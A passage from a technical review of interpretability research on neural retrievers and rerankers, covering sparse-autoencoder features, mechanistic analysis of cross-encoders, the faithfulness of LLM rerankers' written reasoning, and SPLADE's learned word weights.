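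In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the concept-level index for being less accurate than its own dense retriever and for training the autoencoder and testing the search on the same collection. They instead apply an autoencoder to each token's list of numbers, before the retriever merges these lists into one embedding. They trained it on general web text, with 16 active features per token, and ranked passages by running BM25 over the features.

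| Model | Usual score (nDCG@10 on BEIR) | BM25 over features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (keeps one embedding per token) | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, not trained for retrieval | – | 0.245 |

Ordinary BM25 scored 0.419, so features from the untrained BERT were of little use. This control suggests that the useful features come from retrieval training, not from the method itself. The gain was largest on the enlarged collection of "who likes X?" profiles, where single embeddings fail. Contriever's recall@20 rose there from 0.027 to 0.51, though ordinary BM25 reached 0.949. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the features into types. More than half stood for a broad topic, such as archaeology, and about a tenth for a narrow idea, such as buying. About a third stood for one particular word, such as "bridge", so a large part of what this method extracts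 from a neural retriever is keyword matching.

### Changing a ranking through its features

If a feature affects the ranking, changing it should change the results in the way its name suggests. Kang and colleagues increased the activation of chosen features, rebuilt the embeddings and searched again. The query "What is the primary focus of a university education?" can have answers about jobs or about learning. Raising a feature named "employment, salary, wages, jobs, bonuses" increased the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three, and raising one about growth and learning increased the number on that subject from three to five. In a test with another retriever, raising "energy, transformation, healing, vitality, balance" for a question on rehabilitation left the count at zero.

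In larger experiments, Kang and colleagues also raised each query's most activated feature in the relevant documents. The MRR rose to a perfect 1.0 at the largest increase. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, point out that this test is circular, because the relevant documents are used both to choose which embeddings or features to change and to measure the gain. The test shows that changing features can move a known right answer to the top, but not that anyone could find the right feature without knowing the answer. Kang and colleagues themselves call the link between features and results correlational rather than causal.

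Dong and colleagues took 2,000 training queries whose results had improved when a generated passage was added to the query, and found the features that this extra text changed most consistently. For new queries, they added the average change in those features to the numbers inside the retriever, without adding any text. On the TREC 2019 queries, SimLM's nDCG@10 rose from 0.594 to 0.609 and Qwen3-Embedding's from 0.584 to 0.591. The researchers report that random changes helped less consistently. The effect is therefore real but small, and it came from many features combined, so it doesn't confirm the name of any one of them.

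The most direct test on the retriever's own scores is in Xetrieval, the method of Cai and colleagues. They argue that some of what a document is about, such as its possible uses, influences the score without appearing clearly in the autoencoder's features. Their method brings these aspects out in four steps:

1. A language model writes three texts about each training document: a summary, a statement of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers.
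2. The retriever embeds these texts, and three small networks learn to predict their embeddings from the document's own embedding. At explanation time no language model has to write anything.
3. A single autoencoder learns features from the embeddings of queries, documents and generated texts together.
4. The explanation lists every feature that is active in the query and in at least one of the four versions of the document (the original embedding and the three predicted ones).

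For a question about Marx's account of profit, an ordinary autoencoder explained a passage with features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval gave "Surplus value and capitalist profit", which is much more useful, but that feature was active only in a predicted embedding of the document, not in the original. The retriever's score depends on the original embedding alone, so showing that the feature matters requires a test.

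Cai and colleagues therefore edited the original document embedding. To erase a set of features, they removed the part of the embedding that lies along those features' directions, and to retain the set they removed everything else. On all seven of their datasets, which included news, dialogue and argument retrieval, erasing the features shared with the query lowered the document's similarity to it, and retaining only those features raised it. The average effect was larger than for an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of features. Features that were active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effect overall, so erasing them raised the similarity and retaining only them lowered it.

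This is good evidence that the selected set contributes to the score. It is weaker evidence that the names are accurate, because the edit erases the whole set at once, and erasing any directions close to the query's embedding should lower the similarity, whatever they mean. Xetrieval's lead may also come partly from how it selects features. It looks for shared features across four versions of each document and keeps the strongest, whereas the ordinary autoencoder has only one version.

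Cai and colleagues also used 30% of the queries to find features that relevant pairs shared more often than irrelevant pairs did, and tested these features on the other 70%. Suppressing them made retrieval worse on most datasets, and amplifying them maintained or improved it. The exception was Signal-1M, a collection of tweets on many subjects, which may have no common set of important features.

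### Would random features do as well?

People and language models are good at finding a theme in almost any group of texts, so a sensible name for a feature may mean little. One check is to run the same tests on an autoencoder that has learned less. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using the internal activations of two language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. In their main control, the feature directions started at random and had to stay close to their starting points throughout training.

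| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in the numbers that the features reproduce | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| A model predicts from the description where a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A single feature identifies a concept, such as a profession | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing features edits one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The two are almost equal, so passing such tests does not show that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. Stricter controls did worse. Features with completely random directions reproduced only 58% of the variation, and with a random encoder about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

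Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and checked how many each type of autoencoder recovered. Three of the four types found 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. The three included BatchTopK, which Park and colleagues used. Plain TopK, which Kang and colleagues and Cai and colleagues used, found 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of autoencoders.

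Evidence from such controls is more limited for retrieval embeddings. Cai and colleagues included an untrained autoencoder in one experiment, where a language model used each feature's description to predict which texts activate it. Xetrieval's descriptions scored higher than those of both the untrained autoencoder and an ordinary trained one. But they left the untrained autoencoder out of the erase-and-retain experiment, so it is unknown whether random directions would have changed the scores as much. Park and colleagues compared their features with single dimensions, which are a weaker baseline.

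Descriptions are also less accurate on material unlike the training texts. Bouchacourt and Brison trained an autoencoder on BGE embeddings of medical literature and had a language model predict, from the description alone, whether a feature was active in a given text. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 on the training collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others, where 0 would mean the descriptions were useless. Five medical experts did better, classifying 27 of 30 passages correctly when their answers were averaged, but they were tested on features chosen from the 60 with the best descriptions.

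The same work includes an example of a useful feature explanation. One query was about the laboratory checks newborn babies need when they take retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, and the passage with the answer ranked twenty-third. The features "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the wrong passage. Only "infant health" favoured the right one, and it was inactive in the wrong one. An engineer could learn that the search gave too little weight to the patient's age. But these four features accounted for only 53% of one passage's score and 35% of the other's. Bouchacourt and Brison had also trained the autoencoder on relevance labels and ranked passages by its features, so the explanation applies to their modified retriever, not to BGE.

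Even a well-tested set of features is only one possible set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3, changing only the random starting values. They found that only 30% of the features were shared across runs, and concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activations rather than a definitive list of what the model uses.

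Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2, and on average a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time. The features that rarely reappeared were active less often, and removing them did little harm. Together, these features covered much the same region of the space in every run, which suggests that each run divides that region differently, much as a rotation gives new axes to the same embeddings.

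Both studies used language models, and retrieval embeddings may behave differently. If they behave the same way, the council could retrain its autoencoder and get a partly different list of reasons for passage A's score of 0.84, even though the passage and the retriever hadn't changed. An auditor would need to keep the autoencoder along with the explanation, and could train a few more to see which of the named features reappear.

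## What researchers have found inside rerankers

Sparse autoencoders and vocabulary projections explain a dense retriever by describing its embeddings. In many systems, however, the final order is set by a reranker, which has no passage embeddings to describe. Researchers have therefore studied the reranker's network, and in one small reranker they found parts that behave somewhat like BM25. Newer rerankers are large language models that write out reasons before they rank, but their reasons do not always match their scores.

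### Why a cross-encoder is harder to read

A dual encoder embeds a passage without seeing the query, so an engineer can study the embedding once and use the findings for every query. A cross-encoder mixes the query and passage from its first layer. Its input is a start marker, the query, a separator, the passage and another separator. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and a small final step turns the start marker's list into the score.

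The mixing happens in attention heads, several of which work side by side in each layer. In each head, every token t gives a weight to every token j of the input:

weight(t, j) = exp(aₜ · bⱼ / √m) / Σ exp(aₜ · bᵢ / √m)

Here aₜ and bⱼ are lists of m numbers that the head computes from the two tokens, and the sum runs over all tokens i. The weights for t add up to 1, and the head passes information from each token to t in proportion to its weight. Researchers say t "attends" to the tokens with high weights.

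MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. If each word is one token, the query "renew dog licence", a 100-word passage and the three markers make 106 tokens, so the heads compute about 1.6 million attention weights for one score. The numbers for "hound" in passage B also change with the query, so they can't be stored or named in advance. Unlike in BM25, no word has a fixed share of the score. If the resident leaves out "renew", the weights for all the other tokens change too.

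An equivalent query can still describe a cross-encoder's results, but not how the model reached them.

### Early studies of BERT rerankers

Researchers began by comparing rerankers' inputs and outputs. *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (Rau and Kamps, 2022) used a BERT cross-encoder to rerank BM25's top 1,000 passages for the TREC 2020 queries. Of the passages in the cross-encoder's top ten, 33% came from BM25's top ten, 41% from ranks 11 to 100, and the rest from lower ranks. The cross-encoder seldom moved passages that BM25 ranked high to near the bottom, so word matches apparently still affected its rankings.

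To separate word matches from other signals, they hid parts of each passage behind BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word:

| Ranker and input | nDCG@10 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| BM25, full passages | 49.59 |
| Cross-encoder, full passages | 69.33 |
| Cross-encoder, only the query's words visible | 31.70 |
| Cross-encoder, the query's words hidden | 49.89 |

Rau and Kamps masked the query's words in the passages, and the cross-encoder still ranked about as well as BM25 did with those words visible. They concluded that the cross-encoder makes too little use of exact matches. The test can't fully support this, because they had not trained the model on heavily masked passages, which may account for some of the drop in ranking quality. BERT's pretraining may also have let it infer some of the missing words from context.

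Other early work looked at the numbers inside the models. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of it. In 2020, Zhan and colleagues proposed that MonoBERT, a well-known BERT reranker, first processes the query and the passage separately, then lets them interact, and finally combines the results. In 2022, Choi and colleagues found that the numbers BERT stores for words correlate with the words' rarity. According to *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (2025), earlier work had found that MonoBERT's start marker begins to collect signs of relevance only after layer 16.

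Most of this evidence is correlational. As with vocabulary projections, the model may not use the information it contains. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the score changes.

### Tracing a score back through the network

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, studied a version of MiniLM trained on MS MARCO. They started from retrieval axioms, which are rules that a sensible ranking should obey. For each axiom they built minimal pairs, two versions of a passage that differ only in the property the axiom describes. They made these from 10,000 query-passage pairs. In the examples below, the query word is "Quebec".

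| Axiom | Original passage | Changed passage |
|---|---|---|
| More query words should raise the score | "Quebec is a small city in Canada." | The same, with "Quebec." added at the end |
| Words of similar meaning should raise it too | The same sentence | The same, with "Toronto." added |
| Each repetition should add less than the last | Five sentences that begin with a pronoun | "Quebec" replaces the pronouns one at a time |
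| Irrelevant text should lower the score | "Quebec is in Canada." | The same, with up to five sentences on other subjects |

The second example shows that "similar meaning" is a loose description. GPT-4o suggested 20 words, and the program kept the one with the closest embedding, Toronto. But Toronto is a different city, and a page about it would not help someone searching for Quebec.

For the first two axioms, Lu and colleagues used path patching to find out which heads carry the effect of the added word. To test whether one head (the sender) influences a later part of the network (the receiver), they did the following:

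1. Run the model on the original passage and save the output of every part.
2. Run it on the changed passage and save those outputs too.
3. Run the original passage again, but give the sender its output from the changed passage. Hold everything else at its saved value except the receiver, and save the receiver's new value.
4. Run the original passage once more with the receiver's new value, and measure how far the score moves towards that of the changed passage.

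The researchers first found the attention heads that most affected the final score, then worked backwards to find the heads that most affected those. This method separates a head's direct effect on the score or on a later head from effects that pass through other parts of the network.

The search led to three groups of heads:

- **Thirteen matching heads**, in layers 0 to 8, where tokens attend to identical words and, less strongly, to related ones. Adding up a query word's attention to all the words of a passage gives a soft word count, in which "hound" could count as part of a "dog".
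- **Two query heads**, in layers 8 and 9, which pass the signals of the rarer query words to the rest of the query. BM25 has no equivalent.
- **Four scoring heads**, in layer 10, which move the counts from the query words to the start marker. One mostly serves the rarest words, one the commonest, and two the words in between.

The evidence for the matching heads is strong. Their attention weights had a correlation of 0.50 with the similarity of the query and passage words, compared with 0.13 for other heads. When Lu and colleagues replaced the 13 heads' outputs with average values, the mean score of passages with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. The same heads matched both identical and related words, though exact matches had a larger effect on the score.

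Across the scoring heads, the correlation between a query word's rarity and the attention it received averaged 0.67. An earlier version of the work, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, gives the figure for each head, from 0.88 for the head that handles the rarest words to 0.21 for the head that handles the most common words.

BM25 also limits the effect of repetition and discounts long passages. The matching heads seem to limit repetition too, since their attention to a query word rose sharply when it first appeared and then levelled off as it was repeated. The evidence on length is unclear. The main text of *Pathway to Relevance* says that attention to the query's words fell as irrelevant sentences were added, but an appendix says that it rose while the relevance score fell. The model does penalise the extra text, but the matching heads may not be responsible.

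### Where the model keeps a word's rarity

Before the first layer, the model looks up each token in its embedding matrix W, a table with one row of numbers for each of about 30,000 vocabulary entries. Lu and colleagues split this table into simpler ones with singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The components are ordered by size, so the first is the most prominent pattern in the table. Its list u₁ contains one number per vocabulary entry. These numbers correlated at −0.71 with the words' inverse document frequency in MS MARCO, so rare words tend to have low values.

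To check that the model uses these numbers, the researchers edited them. For a query such as "computer science department number", they wrote one passage that repeated only "computer" and another that repeated only "science". Editing the value for "computer" to make the word look rarer raised the first passage's score more than the second's, and the opposite change had the opposite effect. The trend reversed slightly at some edit strengths. The passages are very artificial, but the result is causal evidence, unlike the 2022 correlation.

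Such edits could have practical uses. Lu and colleagues collected 17,537 cases in which inserting an offensive word had considerably raised a passage's score. After they reduced the word's importance, the model ranked the altered passage below the clean one in 80% of cases, and general ranking quality fell by only 1.4%. For the council, a similar edit could make "dog" count for less in every search, but it could not limit the change to cases where the word names a piece of software.

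### How much of the score the parts explain

If the reranker really works like BM25, a simple formula using the soft counts and the rarity values should reproduce its scores. Lu and colleagues tried this one:

score ≈ Σ [ a × r(q) + b × m(q) + c × r(q) × m(q) ]

The sum is over the query's tokens q. The rarity value r(q) is the token's entry in u₁ with the sign reversed, and m(q) is the token's soft count, a weighted sum over the 13 matching heads. The last term corresponds to BM25's product of rarity and frequency. A regression fitted the weights to the model's own scores, with a separate formula for each query length.

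The researchers fitted and tested the formulas on 278,194 query-passage pairs from 12 BEIR datasets, using BM25's top ten passages for each query and holding out a fifth of the pairs for testing. As a control, they fitted the formula to random numbers.

| | Cross-encoder | Formula | BM25 | Formula with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the cross-encoder's scores (median) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
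| Agreement with its order (median rank correlation) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Ranking quality (mean nDCG@10) | 0.510 | 0.451 | 0.527 | 0.350 |

The first row is the main result, and the random control shows that it doesn't come from the fitting alone. A correlation of 0.84 means the formula accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores, against 21% for BM25. The remaining 29% can change which of two passages ranks higher when their scores are similar. Agreement on order also varied widely between queries, with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

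The last row is harder to interpret. The formula imitates the cross-encoder but ranks worse, and BM25 ranked slightly better than both on this test. The test was unusual because it gave the reranker only ten passages, all already chosen by BM25, while a reranker usually receives 100 or more candidates, many of them poor. The experiment therefore shows how well the formula copies the model's scores, but little about what makes a reranker better than BM25 in normal use.

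The formula may miss differences in word sense, as passages A and C show. The matching heads take most of their input directly from the embedding matrix, where "dog" has the same numbers whether it refers to an animal or a program. The formula would tend to count all four uses of "dog" in C fully, as BM25 does. If the cross-encoder ranked A first because C is about software, the formula probably wouldn't capture that reason.

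Lu and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. A linear formula can't copy a non-linear network exactly, other heads may contribute, and the model may use world knowledge from pretraining. They also left out the feed-forward layers, which process each token's numbers after the heads have moved information between tokens. They note that the model may resemble other word-matching formulas as much as it resembles BM25.

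### Do other cross-encoders work the same way?

Path patching takes too much computation to repeat on many models and datasets, so Vast and colleagues used less demanding methods to compare MiniLM with two sizes of MonoBERT. The three models have between 33 million and 340 million parameters. The researchers estimated each head's contribution with a version of integrated gradients, which is also the basis of the pair attributions for dense retrievers. Eight of the ten most important heads in MiniLM were among the 13 matching heads, and because the method was different, this is good support for the earlier finding.

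All three models had attention heads that match words between the query and the passage. Exact matching happened mostly in the earlier layers and matching by meaning in the later ones. The start marker received most of its information in the last layers, largely through the query's tokens. Contrary to Zhan and colleagues' account, the models passed information between the query and passage from the early layers, while they were also processing the words within each.

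MiniLM refined relevance signals in the query and passage tokens before passing them to the start marker, whereas the larger MonoBERT collected rawer signals in the start marker and refined them afterwards. On datasets unlike the training data, MiniLM relied on much the same parts of the model for each dataset, but the MonoBERT models relied on different parts for different datasets. Findings about one reranker on one collection may therefore not hold for another reranker, or even for the same one on new material.

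Word overlap also misled the largest model more. Its two most distinctive matching heads responded much more strongly to relevant passages than to random ones, but they no longer stood out when the irrelevant passages came from a BM25 search, as passage C would.

MiniLM may treat a passage as relevant unless something counts against it, rather than collecting evidence in its favour. Vast and colleagues took a query and an unrelated passage and blocked all attention except the start marker's attention to itself. As they raised that weight from 0 to 1, MiniLM's estimated probability of relevance also rose, with a correlation of 0.92. Neither MonoBERT model showed a steady rise. MiniLM also has heads that are more active when the passage is irrelevant. If MiniLM does work this way, "A ranked first because it contains 'dog'" would be misleading even if the word counts were right.

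This evidence is preliminary. The experiment used one query and one passage. In a related test, MiniLM unexpectedly kept about 80% of its ranking quality when its start marker could receive nothing from any other token. Vast and colleagues take this as a sign that their method of blocking attention leaks information.

Researchers have begun similar work on large language models used as rerankers. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how attention patterns that correspond to retrieval axioms develop while such a model learns to judge relevance. In a study reviewed by Vast and colleagues, Chowdhury and colleagues found that some of these models' internal numbers encode how many of the query's words a passage contains, but they found no linear encoding of the passage's BM25 score.

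### Rerankers that write down their reasons

A large language model can also state its reasons in words, which seems to avoid the need to look inside it. Some of these rerankers are pointwise and judge one passage at a time. Rank1-7B, for example, was trained on 635,000 relevance judgments with step-by-step reasoning, according to *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026), and writes similar reasoning before it answers "true" or "false". Others are listwise and read several passages together. *ReasonRank* (2025) prompts its model to think first and then list the passages' numbers in order of relevance.

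Writing reasons does not always improve the ranking. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained two kinds of pointwise reranker on the same 386,000 or so examples. One answered directly and the other wrote its reasoning first. Both turned the model's raw scores z for the two possible answers into a relevance score:

R = exp(z_true) / ( exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) )

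They also switched off the reasoning in the second kind by inserting a sentence saying the thinking was finished. The table gives average nDCG@10 out of 100 for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reranker | MS MARCO, 1.5B | MS MARCO, 7B | BRIGHT, 1.5B | BRIGHT, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 61.3 | 62.4 | 19.0 | 31.0 |
| Writes reasons first | 55.9 | 57.4 | 15.6 | 27.8 |
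| Trained to write reasons, but switched off | 56.7 | 58.8 | 11.6 | 30.8 |

On average, the models that answered directly did better in every column of the results table, even on BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning. Switching reasoning off helped the larger model on both benchmarks but hurt the smaller one on BRIGHT. Jedidi and colleagues tested only pointwise rerankers of up to 7 billion parameters, all from one model family, so larger models might benefit more from reasoning.

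Researchers attributed the weaker results of a reranker that wrote out its reasons to scores that were too extreme. The 7B reranker that answered directly gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning reranker gave almost none, because once it had written that a passage was relevant, it was nearly certain to answer "true". For the query "how to help a jammed finger", it called a passage comparing jammed and broken fingers "somewhat relevant", answered "true" and scored the passage 0.999, while the direct reranker scored it 0.374. Averaging the scores from eight separate runs of reasoning spread them out and raised the results to 59.2 on MS MARCO and 30.7 on BRIGHT, still below those of the direct reranker.

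### Do the written reasons explain the ranking?

Like other explanations, written reasoning can be plausible without being faithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that unfaithful reasoning can make people in law, medicine or finance overestimate how well they understand a model.

The jammed-finger example is a partial failure of this kind. The text did affect the score, because the same model gave 0.810 with its reasoning switched off. But a person who read "somewhat relevant" would expect a middling score, not one near the maximum. A pointwise reranker's reasons also never mention the other passages. If it calls passages A and B both relevant and scores them 0.999 and 0.998, a reader cannot tell from its text why A comes first.

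A listwise reranker can compare passages in its text, but agreement between the text and the ranking is weak evidence that the reasoning determined the order. *REARANK* (2025) describes a reranker that analyses each passage before ordering them, and uses an example from BRIGHT to illustrate how the reasoning informs the final ranking. The text and the order would also agree if the model had in effect fixed the order beforehand and then generated reasons to fit it. An engineer could test for this by changing the reasoning, for example by deleting the sentence "C is about software", and letting the model continue from there to see whether the ranking changes accordingly.

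Some of the reasoning text may have little to do with particular passages. A listwise reranker often works through a long list in overlapping groups, called windows. *QReason* (2026) reports that the reasoning about the query varies little between windows. Its method generates that reasoning once and gives it to a reranker that does not reason, and the ranking stays strong. Text about what the resident wants may well help the model rank passages, but it can't explain why A ranked above C.

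Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Rank*, found that reasoning can improve a ranking when the model does not have to write the ranking out. They argue that turning an internal judgment into a list of passage numbers can distort it. Their system therefore takes its scores directly from attention:

1. One language model reads the question and up to 50 passages and writes its reasoning.
2. A second model reads the same material, followed by the reasoning.
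3. In two of the second model's attention heads, a program adds up the weights that each word of the reasoning gives to the words of a passage, and averages the totals over the reasoning and the two heads. The result is the passage's score.

The researchers chose the two heads that gave the most attention to relevant passages on 800 labelled questions. With a 4-billion-parameter model, taking the attention from the reasoning instead of from the question raised the average nDCG@10 on nine benchmarks from 80.33 to 82.23. The gain was generally larger where questions had more relevant passages. The system also beat ReasonRank's 32-billion-parameter version by 3.89 points, but the two differ in training as well as in how they produce a ranking, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing the list out.

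Re3Rank generates reasoning as text and a score that anyone can recompute from the attention weights, but the reasoning does not explain why its words attended more to one passage than to another. Training rewarded the reasoning only for improving the ranking, and Yan and colleagues warn that it may not be readable and that they have not tested whether it is correct. The council could therefore get A, B and C in the right order along with a false statement about what C contains.

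## Retrievers designed to be partly readable

Developers can build a retriever whose score is a sum of named parts, as BM25's is. The parts may be vocabulary words, pairs of words or answers to yes/no questions. They show how the score was calculated, whereas feature lists and written reasons describe a score that was calculated some other way. However, a neural network still sets the size of each part, and a part's name sometimes has little to do with its purpose.

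### SPLADE: word weights from a language model

SPLADE searches an inverted index of words, as BM25 does, but a neural network chooses the words and their weights. In *SPLADE* (2021), Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant started from BERT's word-prediction layer, the same layer that Ram and colleagues used to project DPR's embeddings onto words. For each token i of a text, the layer gives a number sᵢⱼ to every entry j in BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 words and pieces of words. SPLADE-v2, the second version, turns these numbers into one weight per entry:

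wⱼ = maxᵢ ln(1 + max(0, sᵢⱼ))

The inner maximum replaces negative numbers with zero, and the logarithm stops a single word from dominating. The outer maximum takes the value from whichever token suggests word j most strongly (the first version added up the values instead). The score of a passage is the dot product of the two lists of weights:

score(q, p) = Σ wⱼ(q) × wⱼ(p)

To keep the lists short, training adds a penalty to the contrastive loss:

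penalty = Σ (average of wⱼ over the texts in a batch)²

A word with a weight of 1 in all ten texts of a batch adds 1 to the penalty, while a word with a weight of 1 in only one of them adds 0.01. Training therefore pushes most weights to zero and discourages giving weight to the same word in nearly every text.

Passage B ("extend the permit for your hound") can now match the query "renew dog licence". Suppose that at the token "hound" the layer gives "dog" the number 3.1. The weight of "dog" in B is then ln(4.1), or 1.4, although the word does not occur there. With invented figures for the other words, the score looks like this:

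| Word | Weight in the query | Weight in passage B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1.8 | 1.4 (added) | 2.52 |
| "licence" | 1.7 | 1.1 (added) | 1.87 |
| "renew" | 1.6 | 0.7 (added) | 1.12 |
| "permit" | 0.8 (added) | 1.9 | 1.52 |
| "hound" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 7.03 |

Three of the five questions about a ranking now have answers much like BM25's. Passage B appeared because of "dog", "licence", "renew" and "permit". Comparing it with another passage takes one subtraction per word, and a passage with a score of zero shares no active word with the query. The fourth question, what would change the order, is harder to answer. If an editor replaced "hound" with "ferret", the weights of all the other words could change too, so an engineer would have to run the network again.

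The words SPLADE adds usually make sense, but not always. Formal and colleagues print the weights for a passage about exercises to correct bow legs. The model added "leg" (1.62), "exercise" (0.64), "bones" (0.63) and "treatment" (0.35), which fit the subject. It also added "arrow" (0.70), presumably from the other kind of bow. A reader can see this mistake at once, an advantage over a dense embedding.

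### Words that seem to have no reason

Other additions are harder to account for. Mackenzie, Trotman and Lin (2021), in *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations*, examined SPLADE-v2's version of the query "androgen receptor define". It contained 25 tokens, 21 of which the model had added:

| Source | Tokens and weights |
|---|---|
| The query (BERT splits "androgen" into "and" and "rogen") | "rogen" 251, "receptor" 242, "and" 225, "define" 59 |
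| Added, and sensible | "hormone" 179, "definition" 162, "meaning" 99 |
| Added, and puzzling | "is" 70, a comma 68, "the" 56, "for" 46, "are" 32 |

In one query's list of weighted tokens, the comma has more weight than "define", a word the searcher typed. The lists are also long. Queries averaged 25 different tokens, compared with about 6 words for BM25, and passages averaged 229, compared with 30. In *Exploring the Representation Power of SPLADE Models* (2023), Mackenzie, Zhuang and Zuccon counted the tokens that SPLADE-v2 added most often to 6,980 MS MARCO queries, which included "him" (35% of queries), "ring" (29%) and "god" (24%).

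The researchers suspected that SPLADE was using such words to store information about relevance. To test whether it could, they retrained it with restricted vocabularies. One model could describe queries and passages only with 150 stopwords, such as "is" and "the". Others had 150 or 768 random words, or the same number of new tokens that had no meaning before training.

| Retriever | Vocabulary | MS MARCO (MRR@10) | TREC 2019 (nDCG@10) |
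|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | All words | 0.187 | 0.497 |
| Dense retriever, trained in a similar way | None | 0.359 | 0.658 |
| SPLADE-v2 | 30,522 tokens | 0.355 | 0.669 |
| SPLADE-v2 without stopwords | About 30,400 tokens | 0.357 | 0.690 |
| Stopwords only | 150 | 0.208 | 0.427 |
| Random words | 150 | 0.234 | 0.516 |
| Invented tokens | 150 | 0.246 | 0.531 |
| Random words | 768 | 0.284 | 0.560 |
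| Invented tokens | 768 | 0.291 | 0.513 |

When the model could represent text only with stopwords, it kept 59% of SPLADE-v2's MRR on MS MARCO and beat BM25, though it was behind BM25 on the TREC queries. With 768 random words instead, it kept 80%. A passage about dog licences might then be represented by weights on unrelated words such as "teapot" and "seventeen", and the search would still work fairly well.

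The experiment shows what SPLADE can do when it has no better words, which may differ from what it normally does. The ordinary model seems to rely little on the odd words. Training without stopwords did no harm, and deleting the 100 most commonly added tokens from queries lowered MRR only from 0.355 to 0.352. Mackenzie and colleagues concluded that their first suspicion about the ordinary model was wrong.

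### A word as a code

The retrained models work because a word can serve as a code for something other than its meaning. The score only requires that the query and the right passage have weight on the same entries. If a developer swapped the columns for "dog" and the comma in every query and passage, the score and the penalty would stay the same, because each would add up the same terms in a different order. The training objective therefore doesn't tie the entry "dog" to dogs. That connection comes from BERT's original training, and training for retrieval can weaken it.

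This resembles the rotation argument for dense embeddings, but it is less damaging. Rotating SPLADE's lists would fill them with small and negative numbers, which the formula does not allow, so only the names of the entries are arbitrary. A person can still see that a particular entry supplied 2.52 points, and can test what it stands for by reading the passages where it is active, as with an autoencoder feature.

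Kim, Lee and Won (2025), in *The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking*, argue that training gradually turns the vocabulary into such codes. The ranking loss pushes the model to give differently worded texts similar lists, and the penalty spreads the weights evenly over the vocabulary, regardless of what the words mean. They trained models on click logs from a mainly Korean search engine and tested them on 20 million page titles. They cut every list to a few entries, so that a search took less computation than with BM25. Under this limit, a model with 100,000 output entries that started from random numbers ranked better than an ordinary SPLADE with 32,000 entries. A third model, also with 100,000 entries but first trained to predict real words, ranked better still. Starting from real words therefore helps, even if training does not preserve their meanings.

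### How much the odd words matter

Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026), in *Understanding Wacky Weights*, measured the oddness of the words a model adds to a text instead of relying on impression. They used the model to retrieve the top passages for the text and checked whether the added words were frequent in those passages and rare elsewhere. A word that usually failed this check got a high "wackiness" score. Even a good synonym would fail if the retrieved passages happened not to use it.

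They then deleted the oddest words from the queries and compared the loss with that from deleting the same number of added words at random. On MS MARCO, SPLADE-v2 lost no more than with random deletions, which agrees with the 2023 result. For SPLADE-v3, its more accurate successor, deleting up to 1,000 of the oddest words was not notably different from random deletion, but deleting many more hurt it considerably more. The loss was clearest in recall@10 and almost absent in recall@1000, so the model seems to use these words to order the best passages rather than to find them.

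On ten BEIR datasets that neither model had trained on, deleting the odd words generally did no more harm than deleting random ones, except on the Quora set of duplicate questions. Polyakov and colleagues suspect that the odd words mostly reflect patterns fitted to MS MARCO. Because the council's pages are a different kind of text, an auditor of its search page might be able to ignore the odd words, but would have to repeat the deletion test on those pages to be sure.

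The researchers also trained variants of SPLADE-v2 to find out what makes odd words common. Their summary measure is higher when more of the vocabulary is odd:

| Retriever | Prevalence of odd words | MS MARCO (MRR@10) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 with words added from its own top results | 0.833 | 0.194 |
| SPLADE-v2 with a different penalty | 0.934 | 0.338 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.947 | 0.403 |
| SPLADE-v2, reproduced | 0.953 | 0.342 |
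| SPLADE-v2 built on ModernBERT | 0.985 | 0.340 |
| SPLADE-v2 built on DistilRoBERTa | 0.989 | 0.302 |

The last two models have vocabularies of about 50,000 entries instead of 30,000, which leaves more spare entries that can become codes during training. The different penalty adds up the weights within each text, so it discourages long lists rather than common words. It reduced the odd words with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not remove them. That model's oddest entries still included names such as "fischer" and "roland".

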